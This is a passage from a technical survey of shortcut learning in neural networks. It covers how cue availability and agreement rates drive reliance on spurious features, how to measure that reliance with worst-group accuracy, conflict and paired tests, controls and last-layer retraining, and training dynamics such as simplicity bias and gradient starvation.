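If both features have an agreement rate of 0.9, the optimal classifier weights them equally. If the cue's rate is 0.85, the formulas above give the core feature about two and a half times the cue's weight, and the classifier is right on 90.7% of new cases, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. When the cue's rate falls to about 0.78, its optimal weight is zero, because the core feature already contains all the information the cue carries about the label.

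To see what a model relies on, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 probe inputs that combine 30 evenly spaced values of the cue with 30 of the core feature. They measure how closely the model's answers follow the sign of the cue, and subtract how closely they follow the sign of the core feature. The resulting reliance score is +1 for a model that uses only the cue and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. *Shortcut bias* is the model's score minus the optimal classifier's:

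shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A model can have a positive shortcut bias even when the cue doesn't dominate. With the cue at 0.85 and the core feature at 0.9, the optimal classifier scores about −0.67. A model that followed both features equally would score 0, so its shortcut bias would be about 0.67. It would also classify about 90% of ordinary test cases correctly, less than a percentage point below the optimum, so its accuracy would barely reveal the bias.

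### Amplification, depth and nonlinear units

The main experiments used 3,200 training cases, a core feature with an agreement rate of 0.9 and no nesting. The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units (a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero). Hermann and colleagues varied the cue's agreement rate and its amplification relative to the core feature, and averaged the results over ten runs.

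When both features agreed with the label equally often, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the cue even when it agreed with the label less often than the core feature did. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the covariance from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

They then fixed the data and varied the network. With the cue's agreement rate at 0.85 and the cue amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. In another experiment, they set both agreement rates to 0.9, amplified the cue 32 times, and compared networks with two layers of 128 units but different activation functions (the operation each unit applies to its input). ReLU and tanh units produced more bias than linear units, which apply no such operation. A single hidden layer of ReLU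 or tanh units was enough to create a bias, while linear models stayed relatively close to the optimal classifier.

The best boundary between the classes in these data is a straight line, which a linear network can represent. Nonlinear units therefore could not improve accuracy, but they still changed which feature the network used.

Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues gave both features the same small amplification, left the cue un-nested and put the core feature behind one or more random layers. Networks then relied on the cue more than the optimal classifier did. This result is harder to interpret because the optimal classifier received the hidden numbers directly, while the network had to extract the core feature. A high shortcut bias could mean that the network couldn't recover the core feature, or that it could have but didn't.

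### Circles, squares and birds

The same hidden numbers can also set the colours of shapes in an image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The cue determined the circle's colour, and the core feature determined the square's. To adjust how easy the cue was to extract, they varied the circle's size instead of using amplification. The square covered 400 pixels, under 1% of the image, and the circle covered one to five times as many.

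ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, relied more on the circle as the circle grew, even though the colours of the circle and the square both had an agreement rate of 0.9. With the circle four times as large as the square, the network still favoured the circle when its agreement rate was lower than the square's. The researchers suggest this could help explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

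They tested that idea on Waterbirds by keeping the bird's agreement rate at 99% and raising the background's. Accuracy on conflict cases fell by much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. The result was similar on photographs of celebrities, with the label "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the cue.

Networks made more use of the bird when the team then enlarged it, cut patches out of the background, turned the background grey, blurred its fine detail or added noise to it. Enlarging the bird also shrinks the visible background, so that test can't separate the two effects. The same changes mattered when the team took a larger network pretrained on a big collection of photographs and retrained only its final layer, although the pretraining helped.

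### What the kernel analysis proves

Hermann and colleagues support these experiments with a mathematical argument. Training an extremely wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new case from its similarity to the training cases. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and it depends on the network's architecture. For a linear network it is the dot product of the two inputs, while for a ReLU network it depends on the angle between them in a more complicated way.

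Hermann and colleagues compare the network's sensitivity to the two features, meaning how much its predictions change when each feature is slightly rescaled. The network depends more on the feature it is more sensitive to. They prove that in linear networks the two sensitivities are always equal, however much either feature is amplified. In ReLU networks the sensitivities differ, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger α × μ. So if the agreement rates are equal, a ReLU network always depends more on the more amplified feature.

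This shows how much amplification makes up for a cue being less predictive. A core feature at 0.9 has a μ of 1.28 and a cue at 0.85 has a μ of 1.04, so the model relies more on the cue once the cue's amplification exceeds the core feature's by about 24%. The 64-fold amplification in the depth experiment is far above that threshold.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities are derivatives of a measure of how closely the original and rescaled predictions align. These derivatives are the same for both features up to the eighth and first differ at the ninth.

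The proof also relies on several simplifications. It covers only networks with one very wide hidden layer, and only amplification, not nesting. It replaces the exact ReLU kernel with the quadratic that fits it most closely on average. It also assumes that the cases in each class scatter very little around their mean. This assumption fits poorly with the experiments, where a feature has an agreement rate of 0.9 because its values scatter widely enough for a tenth of them to have the wrong sign. Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. The proof supports this for one idealised kind of network, and the evidence for deeper networks is experimental.

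*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves a lower bound on how much a classifier relies on a spurious cue. For a weaker cue, the bound holds only if there are fewer conflict cases. An experimenter who makes a cue fainter may therefore have to make it agree with the label more often to get the same failure.

### Cues that compete on equal terms

Another approach is to make several cues equally predictive, without adjusting how easy each is to extract, and see which one a network uses. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) does this with a setup called WCST-ML, named after a psychological test of whether people can change the rule by which they sort cards. The images show simple objects that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In training, each of these properties predicts the label perfectly. One class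 might be large red squares and another small green ellipses, with each class at its own angle.

In the test images, size, shape and colour vary independently. A small red triangle might belong to one class by size, another by shape and a third by colour, so the network's answer shows which property it uses. With three classes, a network that sorts only by colour matches the colour label every time and each of the other labels a third of the time.

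Two of the three architectures, a plain fully connected network and a vision transformer (an attention-based image network), did almost exactly that. The third, a convolutional network, also used colour most but drew somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was stable over ten random initialisations. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, networks used size instead.

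In photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on images like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues suspect the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. Real photographs may contain useful cues that the experimenter doesn't know about.

To explain the ranking, they measured how complex each cue is. They trained convolutional networks of increasing size to predict one property at a time, and recorded the smallest that could fit at least 99% of the training labels. That network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even the largest network they tried, with 273,000 parameters, fell short of 99%. This matches the order in which networks used the cues.

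*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that a network similarly preferred a low-level cue to more abstract symbols that were equally predictive. The network also needed by far the most passes through the data to learn the symbols. When the researchers planted false patterns in the low-level cue, the network began to use the symbols as well.

### Linear and nonlinear features

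When two cues predict the label equally well, a benchmark can show that networks favour one, but not how much accuracy they will give up for it. Measuring that requires making the easier feature less reliable than the harder one. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used inputs of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, so no weighted sum of the digits can compute it and a network needs a hidden layer.

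Hermann and Lampinen kept the agreement rate of the hard feature, an XOR, at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's rate from 0.5 to 1. They measured the network's use of each feature on test data in which the other was uninformative. The network used the hard feature when the easy feature's rate was low, but it already relied more on the easy feature at 0.8, when that feature's rate was still the lower of the two. Some of this may reflect how little data the network had for learning the XOR, since there were only 256 training cases.

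Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided that doubt by checking that their networks could learn the harder features. They defined a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature has one class on the left and the other on the right, so it needs one piece. A "slab" feature arranges the classes in alternating bands, so seven bands need six pieces.

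In one dataset, a single linear feature could predict the label with 95% accuracy, and each of 49 seven-band features could predict it with 100% accuracy. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached 100% on test data, but networks trained with the linear feature present scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling the linear feature among the test cases reduced their accuracy to about 50%, so they were relying on that feature alone. This held for networks with one or two hidden layers and three different widths, even after a search for the best training settings.

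They also made a version with images, each showing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pairs perfectly, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their output. A network trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the same images and reports a method for finding networks that do use the photographs.

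Two papers prove that training can favour a simple feature over a complex one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which a linear feature and a three-band feature each predict the label perfectly. They proved that training makes the weights on the linear feature much larger and leaves those on the banded feature near their starting values. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a linear cue inevitably dominates an XOR core feature when the cue's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Unlike the sensitivity argument of Hermann and colleagues, both proofs cover how the network changes during training.

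### Making the core feature harder

An experimenter can create the same imbalance by leaving the cue alone and making the core feature harder to extract. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) does this with points on a disc that form the arms of a windmill. The core feature is which arm a point lies on, and the cue is whether the point is near the centre or the rim. One setting bends the arms into waves, which complicates the boundary between the classes but leaves the cue as easy to extract as before. In most training cases the cue matches the label, and in the rest it is independent of the label.

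When the cue stopped matching the label, networks of a given size lost more accuracy the wavier the arms were. Larger networks lost less.

In a second dataset, at the opposite extreme, the core feature is as easy to extract as the cue. The points fall into four round clusters, with horizontal position giving the label and vertical position serving as the cue, so a straight line can separate the points by either one. Models trained in the ordinary way hardly relied on the cue until about 99% of the cases came from the part of the data where the cue always matched the label. On the coloured digits of Nam and colleagues, by contrast, networks got fewer than half of the conflict cases right when colour matched the label in 99% of cases.

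When Sreekumar and Boddeti moved the clusters together until they overlapped, networks began to use the cue, and larger networks now did worse than small ones if independent cases were scarce. Overlap makes the core feature wrong about some cases, which lowers its agreement rate, whereas bending the windmill's arms makes the core feature harder to extract but no less accurate. Making a task "harder" could mean either change, and network size had opposite effects in these two cases.

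Noise can be ambiguous in the same way. The documentation of SpuCo, the software that generates SpuCoMNIST, lists a setting that corrupts the digit in a chosen share of images. Joshi and colleagues tried it at 10% and 20%, but only with the largest coloured patch. Ordinary training with that patch already gave 0% worst-group accuracy, so the noise could not lower it.

### Whether availability is circular

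Availability explains nothing if researchers infer it from what networks learn, and the same objection applies to the claim by Geirhos and colleagues about easiest solutions. Some of the literature comes close to doing this. Hermann and colleagues first describe availability as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than the statistics would predict. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut feature partly by the model's behaviour on conflict cases, which ease of extraction should explain.

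Experimenters set how much easier one cue is to extract than another before they train any model, by choosing the amplification factor, the number of nested layers, the number of bands or the size of the patch. Hermann and colleagues therefore call their settings "hypothesized availability". Such a hypothesis can fail, and parts of it did. Amplification made little difference to linear networks, and in SpuCoMNIST, moving from low to medium variation in the patch's position made no difference.

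Researchers can also measure how hard a feature is to extract when it isn't competing with another. Scimeca and colleagues did this by counting the parameters each property needs. Hermann and Lampinen showed images to an untrained network with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from its internal activity. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images where two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, and the trained networks always represented the more readable feature better. Because the ranking came from the untrained network, it could not have been a by-product of what training favoured.

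Some measures mix availability with agreement. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) computes availability from a network's kernel and finds that it rises with the cue's correlation with the label. The measure can also miss a cue that the network learns later than another one. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) proposes a score that rises with the strength of the correlation and with noise on the bird, and falls with noise on the background. This score is reasonable for grading a benchmark's overall difficulty, but it can't show whether availability or agreement caused a failure.

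Constructing the cue doesn't provide a common scale for ease of extraction either. Nobody knows how many extra bands are equivalent to a 64-fold amplification. *Complexity Matters* (2024) notes that studies define an easy feature in drastically different ways. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) considers availability much harder to define mathematically than agreement, and uses one concrete scale, the number of binary digits in a parity feature (whether the count of ones is odd or even). The experiments therefore support claims about particular ways of making a feature easy. Extending those claims to ease in general is a guess, though the various methods mostly show effects in the same direction.

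The objection is strongest for natural images, whose features nobody designed. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the backgrounds in Waterbirds are more available than the birds because networks used them more than the agreement rates warranted, and the objection applies directly to that inference. Their altered backgrounds are better evidence, because they chose each alteration to test a guess about what makes a background easy to use, and the results could have proved the guess wrong.

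## Measuring whether a model relies on the cue

Conflict cases, where the cue and the core feature point to different answers, are rare in any test set that resembles the training data, so average accuracy hardly reflects them. Suppose the cue and the core feature agree in 950 of 1,000 test cases, and a network gets 99% of those right but only 40% of the other 50. Its average accuracy is about 96%. Raising its accuracy on the conflict cases to 60% would raise the average by only one percentage point, which is within the margin of sampling error for 1,000 cases. To find out what the network uses, an experimenter has to score the two groups separately, and can then alter the inputs themselves.

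### Accuracy by group

The first step is to compute the accuracy for each group, meaning each combination of label and cue, and report the lowest, which is called worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues chose the minimum because nobody knows in what proportions the groups will appear later. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst-group accuracy.

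They also found large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on two datasets besides Waterbirds. A network trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the cue, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

A model's worst-group accuracy guarantees a minimum overall accuracy if the proportions of the groups change, but not if their contents change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by altering what the minority group contains, for example its mix of bird species. One existing remedy had looked slightly better than its rivals on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% on the altered data.

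A low worst-group score also doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue, since a group can score badly because its class is rare or its images are hard. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) separately reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training cases, which is usually but not always the worst one. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* compares accuracy across groups and finds so little variation on one benchmark, ImageNetBG, that there is no real worst group. When groups are small, chance also tends to lower the worst-group score. If the 50 conflict cases in the example formed two groups of 25, both with a true accuracy of 40%, the lower measured accuracy would on average be 5 or 6 points too low.

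### Accuracy on conflict cases

Pooling the conflict groups gives a more stable figure, but 50 cases are still very few. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 0.069, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way, from 26% to 54%. In a two-class task that range includes 50%, so the network might be performing at chance when the features disagree. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 conflict cases, or about 7,400 test cases at the same conflict rate.

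Pooling can also hide a difference between the groups. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. They ran the experiment once with the bird as the core feature and once with the background. Because the two always matched, the training data were the same both times, and only the scoring of the conflict cases differed. A network that always followed the background would have scored 0% on these cases in the first experiment and 100% in the second. Instead, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for birds and 36.1% for backgrounds. If the networks behaved alike in both experiments, they must have mostly followed the background in one conflict group and the bird in the other. This happens when a network tends to give one answer, such as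 "waterbird", whenever the features disagree. The 38.4% therefore partly reflects a preference for one class and overstates how much the network relied on backgrounds.

Researchers also run conflict tests on networks whose training data they did not design. The best-known test, introduced by Geirhos and colleagues, uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Its score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When networks could choose any class they knew, their answers matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%. When the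 test restricted them to a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Texture's share of the matching answers fell from 84% to 60% without any change in the networks.

A conflict score also can't show whether following the cue was a mistake given the training data, even when the cue was planted. This is why shortcut bias compares the network with the optimal classifier.

### Paired inputs

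Conflict cases can differ from other cases in more than the cue. To isolate the cue's effect, the experimenter copies an input, changes only the cue, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. If the answer changes, the edit caused it. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) distinguishes edits that flip a prediction by changing a causal feature from those that flip it by changing a confounding one. It makes sense to test edits to both kinds of feature, because a network that always gave the same answer would pass any test that changed only the cue.

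Pairs also solve the shortage of conflict cases. If the experimenter can produce all 1,000 test images with either colour, there are 1,000 conflict cases instead of 50, and the margin of error shrinks from 14 points to 3. If the accuracies stayed at 99% and 40%, the model's answer would depend on the colour in at least 59% of the pairs.

Instead of reversing the cue, some paired tests remove it or add a distraction. *FiLoRA* (2026) measures how often a model's predictions stay the same when the spurious features are removed. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to mathematics problems and reports the loss of accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. This result is harder to interpret than that of a colour swap, because the extra conditions may confuse a model without favouring a particular answer. A fall from 80% to 40% also gets the same score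 as a fall from 10% to 5%, because the measure is relative.

All of these tests depend on the quality of the edit. Kirichenko and colleagues also used two-part images like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the cue and a harder image below as the core feature. They removed the cue by blacking out the top half. But 1s have fewer white pixels than 0s, so a network that still relies on the cue could treat the empty half as a 1.

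### Where the wrong answers go

In a task with ten classes, the wrong answers a network chooses can help show whether it relies on the cue. The network in the example gets 30 of the 50 conflict cases wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 3 of the 30 would match the cue. If 25 match it, confusion is not a plausible explanation. With two classes this test adds nothing, because every wrong answer on a conflict case matches the cue.

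Assuming that errors are spread evenly across classes gives a crude baseline, since networks confuse some classes more than others and may favour common ones. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a measured baseline. It takes examples that contain a suspected cue but have a different correct label, and counts how often the classifier still gives the label associated with the cue. A statistical test checks whether this rate is higher than the rate on examples without the cue. Only cues that pass this test get a paired test, which requires writing new examples. In language models, written reasoning that contradicts the chosen answer can be a further sign of cue reliance.

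### Controls

The network in the example looks much less impressive next to a baseline that cannot see the core feature. A model that saw only the cue would score 95% on average, one point below the network. (In game environments, an agent that cannot see the coin it is meant to collect serves the same purpose.)

A model trained without the cue shows how well the network could have done. Kirichenko and colleagues trained four networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested each on the original images and on the same birds against plain grey:

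| Backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always match the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the top row, which gained nothing in training by using the background, scored 91.9% on the original images. Measured against that score rather than 100%, the shortfall to explain in the row below is 18 points, not 26.

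The network in the bottom row trained on birds against grey, so its training images contained no link between background and bird. Surprisingly, it still did about as badly on the original images as the network trained with 95% agreement. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have hurt its performance, or it may have kept associations from its earlier training on ordinary photographs. Either way, deleting the cue from the training data is a poor control for this test. Randomising it, as in the top row, is better.

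Random seeds matter more here than in ordinary testing. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples, yet their scores on the swapped sentences varied widely. A larger test set would not have narrowed that range, because the networks themselves differed.

A few seeds may not reveal the variation. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), three runs of a disease detector scored 0.3788, 0.3820 and 0.3847 on one measure, with a standard deviation of 0.0030. Two more runs scored 0.3263 and 0.3588, which raised the standard deviation across all five to 0.0245.

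### Features a network represents but does not use

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds got 38.4% on the worst group of original images, but 94.0% when the same birds were shown against grey. It must have contained information about birds that often didn't affect its answers. A network *represents* a feature if a simple classifier can read the feature from its internal activity, and *uses* the feature if its answers depend on it. The tests described so far measure whether a network uses a feature.

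To measure representation, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. After training the whole network in the ordinary way, they froze the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted as in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on the hair-colour task and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI.

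Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to test what group DRO improves. Sagawa and colleagues designed this training method to minimise the error on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features, and the features themselves were no better than those from ordinary training.

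The networks may not have learned about birds from the misleading images. Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a network that had trained on ordinary photographs but never on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2%. Training on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network with more pretraining, it raised the figure only from 94% to 94.3%. On the other image datasets, training on the dataset's own images did improve the features.

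The two-part images are a better test of what networks learn from misleading data, because the networks trained on them started from random weights. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy if the lower image was a handwritten digit (7 or 9) or a piece of clothing (a coat or dress). As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a new last layer for the lower images. Learning the core feature could not have helped these networks in training, but they scored 92.5% on the lower digits, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on photographs of cars and trucks. With perfect agreement between top digit and label, the original network beat this control only on the lower digits, where it scored 99%. So for clothing and photographs, the recovered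 accuracy is no evidence that the network had learned the core feature. At 95% and 99% agreement, the original network beat the control on all three kinds of image.

An untrained network is a useful control for the same reason. Hermann and Lampinen could recover the shape and texture of images from an untrained network with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training sometimes made a feature harder to recover, even when that feature predicted the label perfectly. In their task with an easy feature and an XOR, however, they could reliably recover the XOR only from networks that used it, and more flexible classifiers did not do much better.

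*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer helps mainly when the held-out set is better balanced between groups than the training set, which gives the new layer evidence against the cue. Retraining brought no improvement when the two sets had the same group proportions. The researchers had suspected that fresh data would help because the network had not yet fitted it, but their experiments did not support this.

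A failed attempt to recover a feature is also weak evidence that the feature is missing, because the new layer has its own biases. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse the linear classifiers that researchers fit to a network's internal activity. Such a classifier usually favours small weights. If λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance of the activity in direction *k*, and *v*<sub>k</sub> is how strongly the classifier depends on that direction after rescaling to equal variance, the cost it minimises includes

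Σ *v*<sub>k</sub>² / λ<sub>k</sub>

A classifier needs only small weights to use directions with large variance. A vivid cue can occupy such a direction, so the classifier may depend on it even when a fainter core feature separates the classes better. Whitening, which rescales the activity to equal variance in every direction, removes the advantage of high-variance directions. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and a magnified cue, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than training cases.

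### Telling a shortcut from a loss of ability

When accuracy falls on altered inputs, the network may be relying on the cue, or the alteration may have made the inputs harder to recognise. Testing with a neutral cue helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a network is trained on red and green digits, then tested on blue ones. If it gets 97% of the blue digits right but only 40% of the conflict cases, it can still recognise digits, and the misleading colour is causing its errors on the conflict cases. If it also fails on blue digits, either it never learned the shapes or the unfamiliar colour disrupts it. A control network trained on digits coloured red or green at random can help decide, because it had to learn the shapes. If the control also fails on blue digits, the unfamiliar colour is probably the cause.

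A dispute about photographs shows that comparing the effects of two different kinds of damage can mislead. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one feature at a time instead of making features conflict. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing removed much of the texture, but only 28% after the researchers cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

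Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the two alterations might not remove equal amounts of useful information. Using a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements, they compared the distance between categories with the spread within them, and estimated the damage from each alteration by how much this ratio fell from its value on clean images. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from bending the image, which distorts shape. This reverses the earlier conclusion, but matching the damage may not explain the whole reversal, because they also replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion. A planted colour cue largely avoids the problem of unequal damage, because swapping red for green leaves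 the digit equally legible.

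## How the model and its training change the outcome

Networks that train on the same dataset can learn different rules if they differ in size, earlier training or learning rate. Tracking when a single network learns the cue and when it learns the core feature makes the reasons easier to see.

### Which feature comes first

Qiu, Kuang and Goel did this in *Complexity Matters*, using lists of +1s and −1s as inputs. The core feature is the parity of ten chosen positions, which is +1 if they contain an even number of −1s and −1 if they contain an odd number. The cue is the parity of four other positions. The label always equals the core feature. To set the agreement rate λ, the researchers draw each case with probability λ from the lists where the two parities match, and otherwise from the lists where they differ. A λ of 0.9 gives 10% conflict cases.

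A network can't get partial credit on a parity, because knowing nine of the ten values doesn't help it predict the product. The time a network needs to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of positions, so the cue is far easier to learn than the core feature. The researchers also used "staircase" features. A staircase is the sign of the sum of *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Partial credit is possible here, because learning the shorter products helps the network learn the longer ones. The staircase cue had seven terms and the core feature had fourteen.

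The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and trained on a constant supply of new examples. With parities at 90% agreement, it learned the cue completely before its answers depended at all on the core feature, which it learned later. With staircases, it learned both at the same time.

The time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until agreement reached about 80% and then rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay.

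When training cases were limited, the delay often became a failure to learn the core feature well. In many parity runs with 20,000 fixed cases, the model's final answers were only weakly related to the core feature. On a staircase task with 60,000 cases, accuracy on a balanced test was 88% when the cue and the core feature were unrelated in training, and 78% when they agreed 90% of the time.

At 90% agreement, the network retained the cue after learning the core feature, and a new last layer could still recover it from the network's internal activity after long training. At about 60% agreement, the cue faded as the network learned the core feature. The hidden units had also split into two groups, one with large weights on the cue's positions and the other on the core feature's. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data cut the average weight on the cue's units from 0.97 to 0.01, and on the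 core feature's units from 1.53 to 0.57. This would explain why the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues works so well, since the new layer can ignore the units that carry the cue.

### Gradient starvation

The delay occurs because each training case changes the network only to the extent that the network is still wrong about it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each case pushes the network towards the right answer in proportion to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong one.

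Suppose the core feature is right in all of 100 cases and the cue is right in 90. An untrained network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the cases together push it towards the core feature with a strength of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Once the network has learned to follow the cue with the best possible confidence, 90%, the 90 matching cases push with a strength of 0.1 each, or 9 in total. The 10 conflict cases push with 0.9 each, which is also 9, so the total falls from 50 to 18.

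| Agreement rate of the cue | Push from matching cases | Push from conflict cases | Total, as a share of the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 60% | 24 | 24 | 96% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 64% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 36% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4% |

The last column equals 4λ(1 − λ). Qiu and colleagues derived this factor by assuming that one part of the network has learned the cue as well as possible and the rest has learned almost nothing. It fits their experiments, where the delay was small up to 80% agreement and severe near 100%. The size of the initial gradients probably also contributes to this pattern. At the start of training, the gradient towards a short parity is much larger than the gradient towards a long one, but the cue's gradient is also proportional to 2λ − 1, so a cue that agrees with the label only slightly more often than chance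 gets little head start.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they showed that frequent features of a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks that behave almost linearly and are trained with cross-entropy, when two features differ in strength and occur in the same cases.

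If the cue matches every label, no conflicting examples can counter the network's reliance on it, and the effect of the matching examples on training shrinks towards zero as the network's predictions become more confident. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane that form two crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard forms of regularization (techniques that limit overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary.

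They also tested a penalty on large outputs, which keeps a network from becoming very confident based on one feature. On the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. On images with the digit removed and only the colour left, networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. But the penalised network, unlike the ordinary one, was not highly confident in its predictions, so the digit's shape could still change them. Starvation can't fully explain the ordinary network's failure on this dataset, because colour there predicts the label better than shape does. The penalty also lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%, and the researchers tuned it using the test conditions.

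### A geometric and a statistical cause

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur studied tasks that rule out the usual explanations for why a model relies on a cue. The core feature is always right, a linear classifier can use it, and the cue is sometimes wrong. In the simplest version, the core feature and the cue are each a single number with two possible values. The classifier with the widest margin (the distance between its boundary and the nearest training case) then gives the cue no weight, unless the cue agrees with every label. But on more realistic data with these properties, linear classifiers do use the cue, and the researchers identified two reasons.

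The geometric reason concerns how large the weights must be. On digits and on photographs of objects, the researchers found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more training cases by the same margin, probably because larger samples contain more hard cases. A classifier can avoid much of this cost by letting the cue handle the majority and using the core feature for the few conflict cases. Since margin maximisation amounts to keeping weights small, it favours this mixture. Let *r* be the size of the core-feature weights needed for the conflict cases alone, divided by the size needed for all cases. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

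1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

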